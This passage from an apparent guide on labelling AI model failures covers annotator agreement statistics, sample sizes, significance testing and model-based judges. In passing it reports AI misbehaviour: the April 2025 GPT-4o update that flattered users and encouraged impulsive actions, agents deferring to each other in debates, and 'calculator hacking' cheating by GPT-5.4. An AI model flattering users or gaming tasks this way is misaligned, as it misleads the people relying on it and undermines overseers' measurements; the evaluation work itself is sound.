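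Gwet's objection to kappa is fair, but his alternative, AC1, is questionable for a label like poor tone, because annotators may hesitate over the tone of dozens of responses and still mark few of them. AC1 also gives random labelling too high a score. If two annotators each picked 15 of the 100 responses at random, they would agree on 74.5% of the 100 on average, and their AC1 would be about 0.66, not far below the 0.73 in the example.

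The four counts in the table are more useful than either number to someone who plans to rewrite training examples. Of the 15 responses that A marked for poor tone, B also marked 5, so rewriting all 15 would change 10 that B thought were fine.

### Agreement on "slop"

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* gives unusually detailed agreement figures for labels similar to vagueness and poor tone. People did all the labelling for these figures, and nobody used the labels to retrain the models that wrote the texts.

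The researchers first asked 19 people, mostly from language technology, writing and linguistics, to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, five a low density of information and three tone. The researchers sorted the answers into codes until no new codes appeared, then merged overlapping codes. They merged "vagueness" into "density", a label for text that conveys little for its length.

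Five professional copy-editors tried out the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. When they met to compare their work, they found that they mostly agreed about which stretches of text were bad. They differed over whether to mark every fault or only the most noticeable, and over what the terms meant. Fluency, for instance, could mean correct grammar or language that sounds natural. The researchers clarified the guide and kept three of the editors, each with at least 15 years' experience. After three calibration rounds, in which the editors discussed how to apply the codes, the agreement on 55 shared texts looked like this:

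| Label | Prevalence | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 32.7% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Density | 49.1% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 69.1% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 70.9% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure | 74.5% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The researchers prefer AC1 because the editors used the labels at different rates, and they call the four labels that score above 0.5 dependable. But AC1 is higher the less often the editors used a label, because they had fewer texts to disagree about. Kappa is 0.18 or below for all seven labels, and agreement on tone is almost exactly what chance would produce.

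Figures for single pairs of editors show the problem more clearly. On density, the first two editors had an AC1 of 0.94, which looks close to perfect, but a kappa of 0.37. At least one of them applied the label to 4 of the 55 texts (7.3%). These figures fit only if both editors marked one text and only one of them marked each of the other three. The 0.94 comes almost entirely from the 51 texts that neither marked. On tone, the same arithmetic implies that both editors marked only about 3 of the 22 texts that at least one of them marked, which makes their labels a poor basis for deciding which training examples have the wrong tone.

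The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of annotators and can include partial credit for similar answers. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If one editor labels a text "density" and "relevance" and another labels it only "density", the two sets count as a mismatch in a yes-or-no comparison, but can count as partly alike in alpha. With partial credit, agreement on the sets of labels within each broad theme was 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers describe this as normal for judgements of this kind, and it may be, but the editors still disagreed a great deal.

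The editors agreed no more on the simplest question, whether a text was slop at all. The three pairs had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

### The same passage under different names

The editors agreed much better on where the faults were than on what to call them. Regardless of label, the overlap between the passages they highlighted was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67 for the three pairs. These numbers somewhat overstate agreement, because the formula doesn't correct for chance. It also counts a text in which neither editor highlighted anything as a perfect match, which probably raised the score of the pair who marked least. Even so, the gap between 0.64 and a kappa near zero is wide, and the guide accounts for some of it.

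A response to the tenant might open with "Clear and respectful communication with your landlord is an important part of resolving any issue that may arise in your home." An editor could label this sentence "density", which covers generic statements that would fit almost any context. The editor could also label it "tone", which included verbosity in the final scheme, because the sentence is wordy for what it conveys. "Relevance" covers text that misses the particulars of a request. The guide's example is a reply that lists the health benefits of running to someone who wants a faster marathon time. In a codebook like the one for the boiler responses, that reply would be a clear case of vagueness.

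So three competent editors could highlight this sentence, each give it a different label, and all be following the guide. How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. The highlights are enough for cutting weak sentences from training responses, since all three editors would cut this one. But the disagreement makes counts unreliable for finding out whether vagueness is the most common failure, because the label a fault gets depends on who read it.

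The editors also differed in how many passages they highlighted. In the news articles, one averaged 12.6 per article, another 5.9 and the third 3.7. When they discussed the differences, they attributed them to editing style. The guide had told them to concentrate on the most significant problems, but this left each editor to decide which problems were significant.

### Failures defined by events

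Annotators probably agree more about things that either happened or didn't. Some of the highest agreement figures come from systems in which several language model agents share a task and pass each other messages. Annotators of these systems label a run, the full record of one attempt, and many of the failures are events in that record, such as an agent repeating a step.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three such systems on web tasks. Three people with software engineering backgrounds labelled every run separately, using four categories that could overlap. The researchers used the labels to choose where to intervene in a failed run, and did not train a model on them. The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappas, a version of kappa for three or more annotators.

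| Category | Kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint in the task | 0.70 | 90.9% |
| Repeated itself or stalled | 0.37 | 68.8% |
| Left an error or missing condition unresolved | 0.72 | 79.3% |
| Plan, action and outcome did not match | 0.69 | 82.7% |

Three of the four are far above anything in the slop study. The annotators also had to find the earliest step at which the run went wrong and something could have been done about it, and in 73.9% of runs all three picked the same step. (They chose a main category as well, with a reported kappa of 0.62. That figure is hard to square with the final labels. It implies that about 85% of the original choices fell in a single category, and no category has more than 38% of the final ones.)

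Repetition is the exception, although it sounds like the easiest of the four to observe. Annotators can see that an agent repeated a step, but because repeating a step is often sensible, they must judge whether it was a failure, just as with the second apology in a response. An agent that reloads a page once after an error has done nothing wrong, and the annotator must decide when another try became pointless.

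Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *The Collaboration Tax*, with what look like plain yes-or-no questions. They gave two models different halves of a puzzle to solve by talking, without training either one, and asked four experts to label 100 of the conversations. Two of the four questions were whether either model had asked the other for a specific fact, and whether the model receiving an answer had visibly reworked it before accepting it. Kappas ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 across the four questions.

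Annotators can reach higher agreement than in any of these results. Luan and colleagues took their categories from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. Its developers worked with six expert annotators, revised the definitions through repeated tests of agreement, and reached a kappa of 0.88. The table shows the agreement Luan and colleagues got after merging and extending some of the modes and giving them to different annotators. The stalled category, which had the lowest agreement, combines the MAST modes for repeating steps and for not knowing when to stop. A kappa measures agreement among particular people applying particular definitions to a particular batch, so a team that borrows a taxonomy has to measure its own kappa.

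### Sharper rules and merged labels

When agreement is low, the obvious remedy is a clearer rule. Luan and colleagues apply the repetition label only if the agent repeats itself after the record has shown that its plan cannot work. A first failure, one justified retry, or a retry with new information doesn't count. They present this rule partly as a response to the kappa of 0.37, but report no second round of labelling to show that it helped. It still looks like a good rule, and a similar one for apologies would be easy to write. In the slop study, the editors clarified their terms and went through three calibration rounds, but without agreement figures from before and after, we can't tell how much this helped. MAST provides the best evidence that revising definitions works, but its failures are mostly in what agents did, so the result may not carry over to tone.

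Another remedy is to merge labels that annotators confuse. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled 200 failed debates between models, using a taxonomy that the researchers had built largely with other models. (The project trained only a small statistical predictor of errors.) Their agreement was 0.73 on the detailed labels and 0.82 on the six broad categories that contained them.

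Some of that gain is automatic, because two annotators who choose different labels from the same category now count as agreeing. The measure was Jaccard agreement, which is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either used. It doesn't correct for chance agreement. This matters a lot here because, by the researchers' count across their whole collection, 94.9% of failed debates had a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% had a faulty consensus. Two annotators who assigned just these two categories to every debate, without reading any, would agree perfectly.

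Merging labels can also fail to produce good agreement. The slop study's "tone" label combined fluency, verbosity, needlessly complex words and tone itself, and it had the lowest kappa of the seven labels. The four have little in common except that they concern style, so the editors had more ways to disagree about what the merged label covered.

A better test for merging two labels is whether they lead to the same repair. In the boiler codebook, flattery and needless apology could become one label for empty courtesies, since the repair for both is to delete a phrase. Merging "vague" with "incomplete" would probably raise agreement as well, but vague responses need to be replaced with a drafted letter, while incomplete ones are letters that need one more sentence.

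### Adjudication

Even with good rules, two annotators will label some responses differently, and someone has to decide which labels to count. In the example at the start, poor tone appears in 25% of responses if one annotator's mark is enough, 5% if both must mark it, and 15% by either annotator's own count. The choice of counting method could move poor tone from near the top of a list of failures to near the bottom.

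Many projects give the decision to an adjudicator. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator read each run with the other three people's labels and evidence, and could overrule all of them. For 100 of the 536 runs, the final annotation was one that none of the three had proposed in full. The fourth changed 23 of the 210 annotations on which all three had fully agreed. The fourth also added 123 labels that nobody had given, 86 of them for stalling. In those 86 cases the three annotators had agreed that there was no stalling, but the adjudicator judged that they had all missed it, so high agreement can come from a shared oversight.

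The adjudicator had more information than the original annotators, so the final labels may well be better. But the published kappas only measure agreement among the three original annotators, and nobody measured the consistency of the adjudicator, who produced the labels that people will use. Luan and colleagues released the original annotations alongside the final ones, so others can see where the two sets differ. A team labelling its own responses can do the same without extra work.

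### The case for one expert

If one person makes the final decision anyway, that person could do all the labelling. Husain and Shankar call such a person a "benevolent dictator", and the agreement figures give the idea some support. Three skilled editors with a shared guide and several rounds of discussion still agreed on the tone label no more often than they would by chance. Averaging their labels would produce a standard that none of them holds. A single housing adviser at least has a definite idea of a good letter, can explain it, and can apply it to both the training data and the responses.

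One person's labels are also good enough for some comparisons. If the adviser is a little too strict about vagueness, the count will be too high both before and after retraining, so much of the error cancels out when the two counts are compared. This only works if the adviser stays equally strict, and each count still overstates how common vagueness is.

When one person does all the labelling, that person's habits become the standard. A developer who had hired only the third copy-editor would have found more than three times as many faults in each news article as one who had hired only the second. The developers would also have learned different things about what makes a text bad. In the news articles, the first editor's verdicts of slop were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. The second's were clearly associated only with low density, and the third's had no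 statistically significant association with any of the labels. A developer who hired any one of these editors would have had a consistent set of labels and no sign that another expert's labels would have led to different repairs.

A modest amount of double labelling would reveal this. The copy-editors in the slop study charged $35 to $45 an hour and took about four to seven minutes over each short answer, so a second set of labels for 100 answers would have cost between about $230 and $525. Having a second person label only part of the batch would cost less. It is also worth having the expert relabel about twenty responses after a week, without seeing the old labels. If the two sets don't match, the expert doesn't yet have a consistent standard for other annotators to follow.

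### When readers really differ

When annotators disagree about tone, it may be a mistake to count the disagreement as error, as we have so far. Some tenants will find "That sounds hard with a baby in the flat" kind, and others will hear a machine pretending to care. If two annotators disagree about it, both may be correctly reporting how it reads to them, and no boundary rule will make either reading a fact about the sentence. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) cites researchers who oppose forcing annotators of offensive language to agree, and others who argue that pooling preferences favours the majority's taste and ignores everyone else's.

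Their own experiment helps to show how much disagreement is of this kind. They took 720 prompts, each with two responses, from a public set of training data, and had 33 computer science students judge the responses. Two students judged each pair. Each student rated each response from 1 to 5, and also saw the pair together and either chose the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined so that students could interpret it for themselves. The researchers did not train a model on the judgements.

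Annotators agreed little or no more when choosing between two responses than when rating them, although developers often collect preferences because they expect people to find comparing easier. Using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. When the researchers reduced the ratings to a simple choice between the two responses, agreement was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for preferences. A team that can't agree on labels for tone therefore shouldn't expect to solve the problem by collecting preferences instead.

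The researchers also compared the pairs that divided people most in each format, by at least three points on a five-point scale. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. Responses that were simply ambiguous should have divided people in both formats, so the low overlap suggests that disagreement depended heavily on how the researchers put the question.

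That weakens the case for discarding responses that annotators disagree on. Dropping the divisive items removed roughly a tenth of the data and raised the weighted kappas to 0.70 and 0.72, and the researchers describe what remained as high quality. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, and asking in the other format would have removed mostly different items. Pooling all four judgements of each pair left overall agreement unchanged.

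Each student's choices in one format matched the choices implied by their own ratings in the other with a kappa of 0.50, while two different students using the same format reached about 0.4. If the disagreement came mainly from stable differences in taste, students should have agreed with themselves far more than with each other. The change of format will have lowered the first figure, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement was noise. Some of the disagreement over tone presumably reflects real differences in taste, and some comes from annotators who would answer differently if asked again.

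Relabelling can separate the two. If A marks the line about the baby as poor tone both times and B passes it both times, they differ in taste, and both answers are worth keeping. With five annotators, the record could say that two of the five objected, instead of giving only the majority label, "fine". Averaging those shares over all the responses gives a prevalence without a rule for breaking ties. The shares also distinguish openings that nearly everyone dislikes, which are safe to cut from the training data, from those that some tenants would miss. If A's answers change from one week to the next, there is no minority view to preserve, and the label needs a better definition or should be dropped from the codebook.

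## What can a small hand-labelled sample show?

Even if annotators agree on every label, a hundred or so responses is a small sample from a model that may write millions a day. Whether the sample is large enough depends on the question. A single response can prove that a failure exists. Estimating the failure's rate to within about five percentage points takes a hundred responses or more, and showing that retraining made it rarer can take hundreds or thousands.

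### Finding a failure

If a failure has prevalence $p$, the chance that a random sample of $n$ responses contains no case of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of responses are vague, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.6%. If 1% are vague, that chance rises to about 37%, and researchers would have to read about 300 responses to bring it down to 5%. A hundred responses are therefore enough to find the failures that users run into every day, but will often miss rare ones. If one response in a thousand gives dangerously generic advice about a gas leak, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it.

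If annotators find no needless refusals in 100 responses, the true prevalence could still be about 3%, since a model with that prevalence would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no failures of a given type, the upper limit on their prevalence is 3 divided by the number of responses.

A sample with no failures also doesn't show how often the model fails on kinds of prompts that the sample left out. In one of the four test categories in *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures, the small model Qwen3-7B had no failures on about 180 "direct" prompts, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate for such prompts at 2.1%. It failed on 92.2% of the "wrapped" prompts in the same category.

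### Estimating prevalence

If annotators mark 8 of 100 responses as vague, another 100 from the same model might include 5 or 12 vague ones, so the 8% estimate needs a range around it. This is usually a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would include the true prevalence in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook method gives 2.7% to 13.3% here, but it is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results and found that its 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a sample contains no failures, the interval shrinks to nothing, as though the researchers had proved that the failure never happens. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications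 to Large Language Models*, also found accurate for small samples. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of responses with the failure and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The effect is roughly that of adding four imaginary responses to the sample, two vague and two not. For 8 in 100, it gives 4.1% to 15.0%.

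A sample of 100 responses is precise enough for some decisions. In the invented boiler example, 34 of 100 responses were vague and 6 had a needless apology. The intervals are about 25% to 44% and 3% to 12%, so vagueness is the more common problem. But if one failure has 12 cases and another has 8, the sample can't show which is more common, so the ranking is a poor basis for setting priorities. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many responses. With 32 vague responses in 400, the interval would still be about 6% to 11%.

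All these intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They leave out annotator error, which can easily be larger.

### Several responses from one user

The formulas also assume that the responses are independent, which probably isn't true if 100 responses come from 20 tenants, five each. A tenant who writes "boiler broken help" is likely to get vague answers all week, while one who writes three careful paragraphs may never get a vague answer.

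Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which Anglin applies to labelled text:

$$1 + \rho(B-1)$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses per user, and $\rho$ measures how alike one user's responses are. It is 0 if knowing the user doesn't help predict the label, and 1 if all of a user's responses get the same label. With five responses per user and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 responses carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The interval for 8% widens to about 3–20%. Anglin's simulations suggest a further correction when there are few users, which makes the interval slightly wider.

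It is simpler to take one response per user. Several responses to the same prompt also can't be treated as independent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of how readily chat models side with their users, collected repeated responses to each prompt and grouped them by prompt in the analysis, so that three answers to one question didn't count as three independent results.

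### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise reading at least 100 records and continuing until further records stop revealing new failure types or changing existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. It is hard to recognise because, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types." If each response had a 5% chance of showing a new type, there would still be a 36% chance of finding none in twenty responses.

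There is a simple way to estimate what is missing, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers. The annotator counts the types that have appeared exactly once, $f_1$, and divides by the total number of labels, $N$:

$$P(\text{next label is a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Suppose annotators have assigned 100 labels of 12 types, and five of the types have appeared only once. The chance that the next label is a new type is then about 5%. If the 100 labels were shuffled and dealt out one at a time, the last one would be a new type only if no other label matched it, which is true of five labels in 100.

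The estimate doesn't show how many types remain. A 5% chance of seeing a new type could come from one fairly common missing type or fifty very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the annotators divide failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out, for a similar count, that treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the number seen once. Annotators therefore have to sort their notes into categories before applying the formula. Otherwise, notes such as "says sorry three times" and "keeps apologising" would count as different types, and the annotators would conclude that almost everything was still undiscovered.

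With few labels, the estimate comes with almost no guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical bound on its error:

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted risk that the error is larger than this. For 100 labels and a 5% risk, the bound is 52 percentage points. It has to hold in the worst case, and the estimate will usually be much closer, but an annotator can't treat "5%" as a firm figure.

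Researchers who recalculate the estimate after every response, and stop the first time it looks low enough, will also tend to stop on a value that is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a limit that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The paper explains the limit as a betting game. Before each response, a gambler bets that the chance of a new failure type is below some threshold, say 10%. If the response shows nothing new, the gambler's money grows by up to 10%. If it shows a new type, the gambler loses up to 90% of the money. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the odds are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. So if the money reaches 20 times the starting amount, researchers can stop with 95% confidence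 that the chance of a new type has fallen below 10%.

A gambler who always bet the maximum would get there after 32 responses in a row with nothing new, but real data can require many more. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. Models identified the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types, though they did not train a model on the labels. They needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. A codebook with nine broad labels would saturate much sooner, partly because broad labels group together failures that finer labels would separate into new types. Li and colleagues also point out that their method ignores severity, so the failures not yet seen could include a disastrous one.

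### Broad categories and rare labels

Pitre and colleagues, who studied failed debates between models, measured how quickly a long list of failures comes into view. Their taxonomy has six broad categories and 26 labels at its finest level. They drew random samples from their 3,211 failed runs, ten for each sample size, and checked which labels turned up. Samples of 50 were enough to recover every broad category, but not every fine label:

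| Failed runs sampled | Finest labels recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

This result probably overstates how much a small sample can show. The runs carried nearly five labels each, so 50 runs supplied more than 200 labels, while 100 chat responses with one label each would supply only 100. The exercise also tested whether a sample contained labels from a finished list, which is easier than discovering them without one. Models assigned the labels, and people checked 200 of the runs. The models were also told not to keep tiny one-off labels when consolidating the list, so it may be missing some of the rarest failures.

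Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery in place of independent judgement, was among the slowest labels to appear. It occurred in only one run, which a sample of 50 has less than a 2% chance of including. The models gave in to each other far more often than this suggests, since a separate label for agents that agreed because others agreed applied to 1,053 runs. Sycophancy looked almost nonexistent because of how the two labels were divided, and reading more runs would not have changed that.

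### Choosing which responses to read

Complaints are more convenient than a random sample, and many teams start with them. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it greatly exaggerates how common those failures are.

Suppose 5% of a model's responses get a thumbs-down. A team reads 50 of these and 50 of the rest, and marks 30 of the first group and 4 of the second as vague. That makes 34 in 100. But the disliked responses are half the sample and only a twentieth of what the model writes, so the team has to weight each group by its real share:

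$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 8\% = 10.6\%$$

The estimate is less than a third of the raw count. It is also quite uncertain, with a range of roughly 6% to 21%, almost entirely because the sample included only 50 ordinary responses. A simple random sample of 100 would have given a slightly better estimate of prevalence, but only about 11 vague responses to learn from.

Li and colleagues make the same kind of correction for testers who deliberately try some tasks more often than users do, which only works if the testers know how much more often. Researchers can't correct the counts from the agent-assisted search that Husain and Shankar recommend, because nobody knows how likely the agent was to pick any given response. The search is good for finding failures and collecting examples, but its counts don't measure how common each type of failure is.

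Prompts chosen for their difficulty can even mislead us about whether a model is getting better or worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how OpenAI's new models would misbehave after release. They took a random sample of real conversations, had the new model write the next response, and used another model to label the results. They compared these forecasts with those from an older OpenAI test made up of prompts that had caused failures before. For misbehaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance.

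Williams and colleagues also searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour first, then finalised the list and the labelling instructions, and only then estimated prevalence. A small team can do the same by using one batch of responses to write the list and instructions, and a fresh random batch to count failures.

An estimate from a big sample can also be badly wrong. Their study predicted that a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and the real product, which collecting more responses would not have fixed.

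Reading only failures has another drawback, which is that it can't show whether successful responses have the same faults. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 debates that reached the right answer, and 91.2% contained at least one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Persisting with a wrong approach after a correction occurred in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. Someone who had read only the failed debates might have set out to fix the reasoning errors. (The model worked from different instructions for the successful debates, so the researchers interpret only large gaps.)

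### Showing that retraining helped

Suppose annotators mark 12 of 100 responses as vague before retraining and 6 of 100 afterwards. This result is compatible with no change in the true rate, even though the observed rate halved, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 2. If the true rate had been 9% both times, two samples of 100 would differ by at least 6 percentage points about one time in six.

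Under the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely, the same counts still give about a 92% probability that the retrained model is less vague. A developer choosing between the two models could reasonably act on that, but it would be weak support for a general claim that the new training data work.

Researchers can calculate beforehand how many responses they need. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change if it is real. For a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the number of responses needed from each model is

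$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The table shows what it takes to detect a halving.

| True change | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 34% to 17% | about 100 |
| 12% to 6% | about 356 |
| 6% to 3% | about 750 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,670 |

So with a hundred responses per model, the team in the boiler example could test whether vagueness had halved, but not whether needless apologies had. Detecting a small change in a common failure also takes many responses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* reports a calculation, made when planning the study, that distinguishing 50% from 57% would require 796 responses per condition.

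The last figure in the table comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), an analysis of tests that try to provoke harmful responses. It found that a test using AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A set that size can be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is low, but comparing two low rates is much harder.

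Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts tend to get vague answers from any model and these no longer add noise. The comparison then depends on the prompts whose label changed. Suppose vagueness falls from 12 to 6 responses on the same 100 held-out prompts. If six responses improved and none got worse, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided 3% of the time. If eight improved and two got worse, the p-value is 0.11, and if eleven improved and five got worse, it is 0.21. The totals are the same in all three cases, so a team should report how many responses improved and how many got worse.

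Small paired tests can still be inconclusive. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compared how models handled the same flawed problems under different prompts, without retraining them. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 problems under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. Four results improved and one got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.38.

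The original model should answer the held-out prompts too, so that the "before" figure doesn't come from the batch that led the team to choose the failure. If they picked vagueness because it had the highest count, some of that count was probably luck, and a second sample would tend to show less vagueness even without retraining. This drop is larger if they retest only the prompts that produced vague responses the first time.

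### Testing many labels at once

Testing each of nine labels for improvement makes a false alarm more likely than running a single test. If retraining changed nothing and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 37%, assuming the tests were independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so with nine labels a result needs a p-value below about 0.006 to count as significant.

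Pitre and colleagues ran 252 tests of how features such as the number of agents affected failures. Even if no feature had an effect, they could have expected about 13 significant results by chance. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It is less strict than dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so it suits a broad search in which a few false findings are tolerable.

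For retraining, it is better to name the target failure in advance. If the team rewrote training examples to reduce vagueness, the change in vagueness is the main test and needs no correction for also testing the other eight labels. The team uses those labels to catch side effects, and a strict correction would make real harm easier to miss. If incomplete responses rise from 5 to 11, the team should read the new cases even though the rise could be chance, because reading them takes an hour and an undetected problem would reach users.

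### GPT-4o in April 2025

A large sample helps only if someone measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

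Before the release, the new version had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of users who got the new version with those of other users. OpenAI says the A/B tests involved a small number of users, but that was presumably far more people than the few experts who tried the model by hand. Some of those experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead, and later called that the wrong decision.

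Adding more users to the A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between responses, and people often like being agreed with. A bigger sample would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. The test also shared a weakness with the training, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI thinks this addition helped cause the problem.

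The experts hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. A small labelled sample could have revealed the problem if somebody had written a definition of sycophancy and looked for it. If even one response in ten was clearly sycophantic, 50 random responses would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one case.

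OpenAI has since said that it will give spot checks more weight and block a release over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. It gives no figure in its account for how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much weight a hunch should get by itself. But a team can check a hunch in an afternoon by labelling 50 responses from the old model and 50 from the new one.

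## How much of the labelling can a model take over?

Showing that retraining made a rare failure less common can take thousands of labelled responses, more than most teams can read. Teams can instead use a model judge, which is a language model that labels responses. It could propose the failure types, group the notes that people have written, or apply a finished codebook to more responses. Models are most reliable at applying a codebook, but people still have to label some of the responses to correct the model's count.

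### Proposing the failure types

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, used models for both the open coding and the axial coding. A model compared each failed response with a correct answer and described the response's most important error, without a list of failure types to choose from. It then sorted its descriptions one at a time into existing failure types, adding a new type when needed, and produced a table of types and counts.

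To test GPT-4o's descriptions, the researchers wrote their own for 297 failures in tasks such as translation, school mathematics and answering questions from documents. The two descriptions named the same issue in 66% of cases, according to another model that compared them. When two of the researchers described the same 100 failures, their descriptions matched in only 57%. Some of these mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "the response is incomplete" and "generation was stopped too early".

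The 66% is an average over very different tasks. GPT-4o matched the person on 94% of failures in converting pizza orders into a structured format, 56% in following general instructions, and 19% in answering lifestyle questions. Writing a letter for a tenant is closest to following general instructions.

The models also had help that isn't available for most chat responses, namely a correct answer and the information that the response had failed. When the researchers included correct responses, the models reported faults that weren't there. When the models could list several faults per response, GPT-4o tended to list three, whatever the response. A model reported errors in most of Pitre and colleagues' successful debates, and this tendency may account for some of those errors.

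The reports can still be useful. Chirkova and colleagues used them to revise the prompts and settings for three reasoning tasks, without training a model. Scores rose from 4% to 62% on questions about dates, from 0% to 86% on sorting words and from 78% to 80% on recommending films. In the first report on dates, the most common issue was correct answers being marked wrong because they contained extra text. Someone reading a few of the failures would probably have noticed that too.

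*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on a larger scale. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy it produced from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, the model gpt-oss-120b listed what a correct response needed, checked the failed response against the list and named the first major error. It then merged the names, batch by batch, into 17 categories. The most common was "missing required element", at 15.6% of failures.

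None of the 17 categories covers vagueness or tone. Most of the datasets test subjects like mathematics, code and medicine, where tone hardly matters. The instructions also told the model to name categories after core abilities and to set aside ambiguous or subjective errors as "hard to analyze". When the researchers repeated the process with a reworded prompt and a larger sample, the new categories included "Tone/Style Mismatch".

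Another model did most of the checks on ErrorMap. It accepted 91% of the explanations and preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time, though the second test is easy because a random category is usually plainly wrong. The results were less reassuring when the researchers compared 100 pairs of error names by hand. The names in each pair came from differently worded prompts, and in 25 pairs they described different errors. The researchers did not train a model on the taxonomy, and they acknowledge that using models to analyse models' mistakes is somewhat circular.

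### Grouping people's notes

Chirkova and colleagues tested grouping separately, using a score that is 0 for random groups and 1 for groups identical to the correct ones. They had GPT-4o reword a known list of issues in many ways, then asked models to group the rewordings. GPT-4o scored 0.73 when it took them one at a time. On the real failures, it scored 0.14 against a person's groups. Part of that gap comes from the earlier step of describing the failures, because GPT-4o was grouping its own descriptions and not the person's notes. The researchers also didn't measure how closely a second person's groups would have matched the first's.

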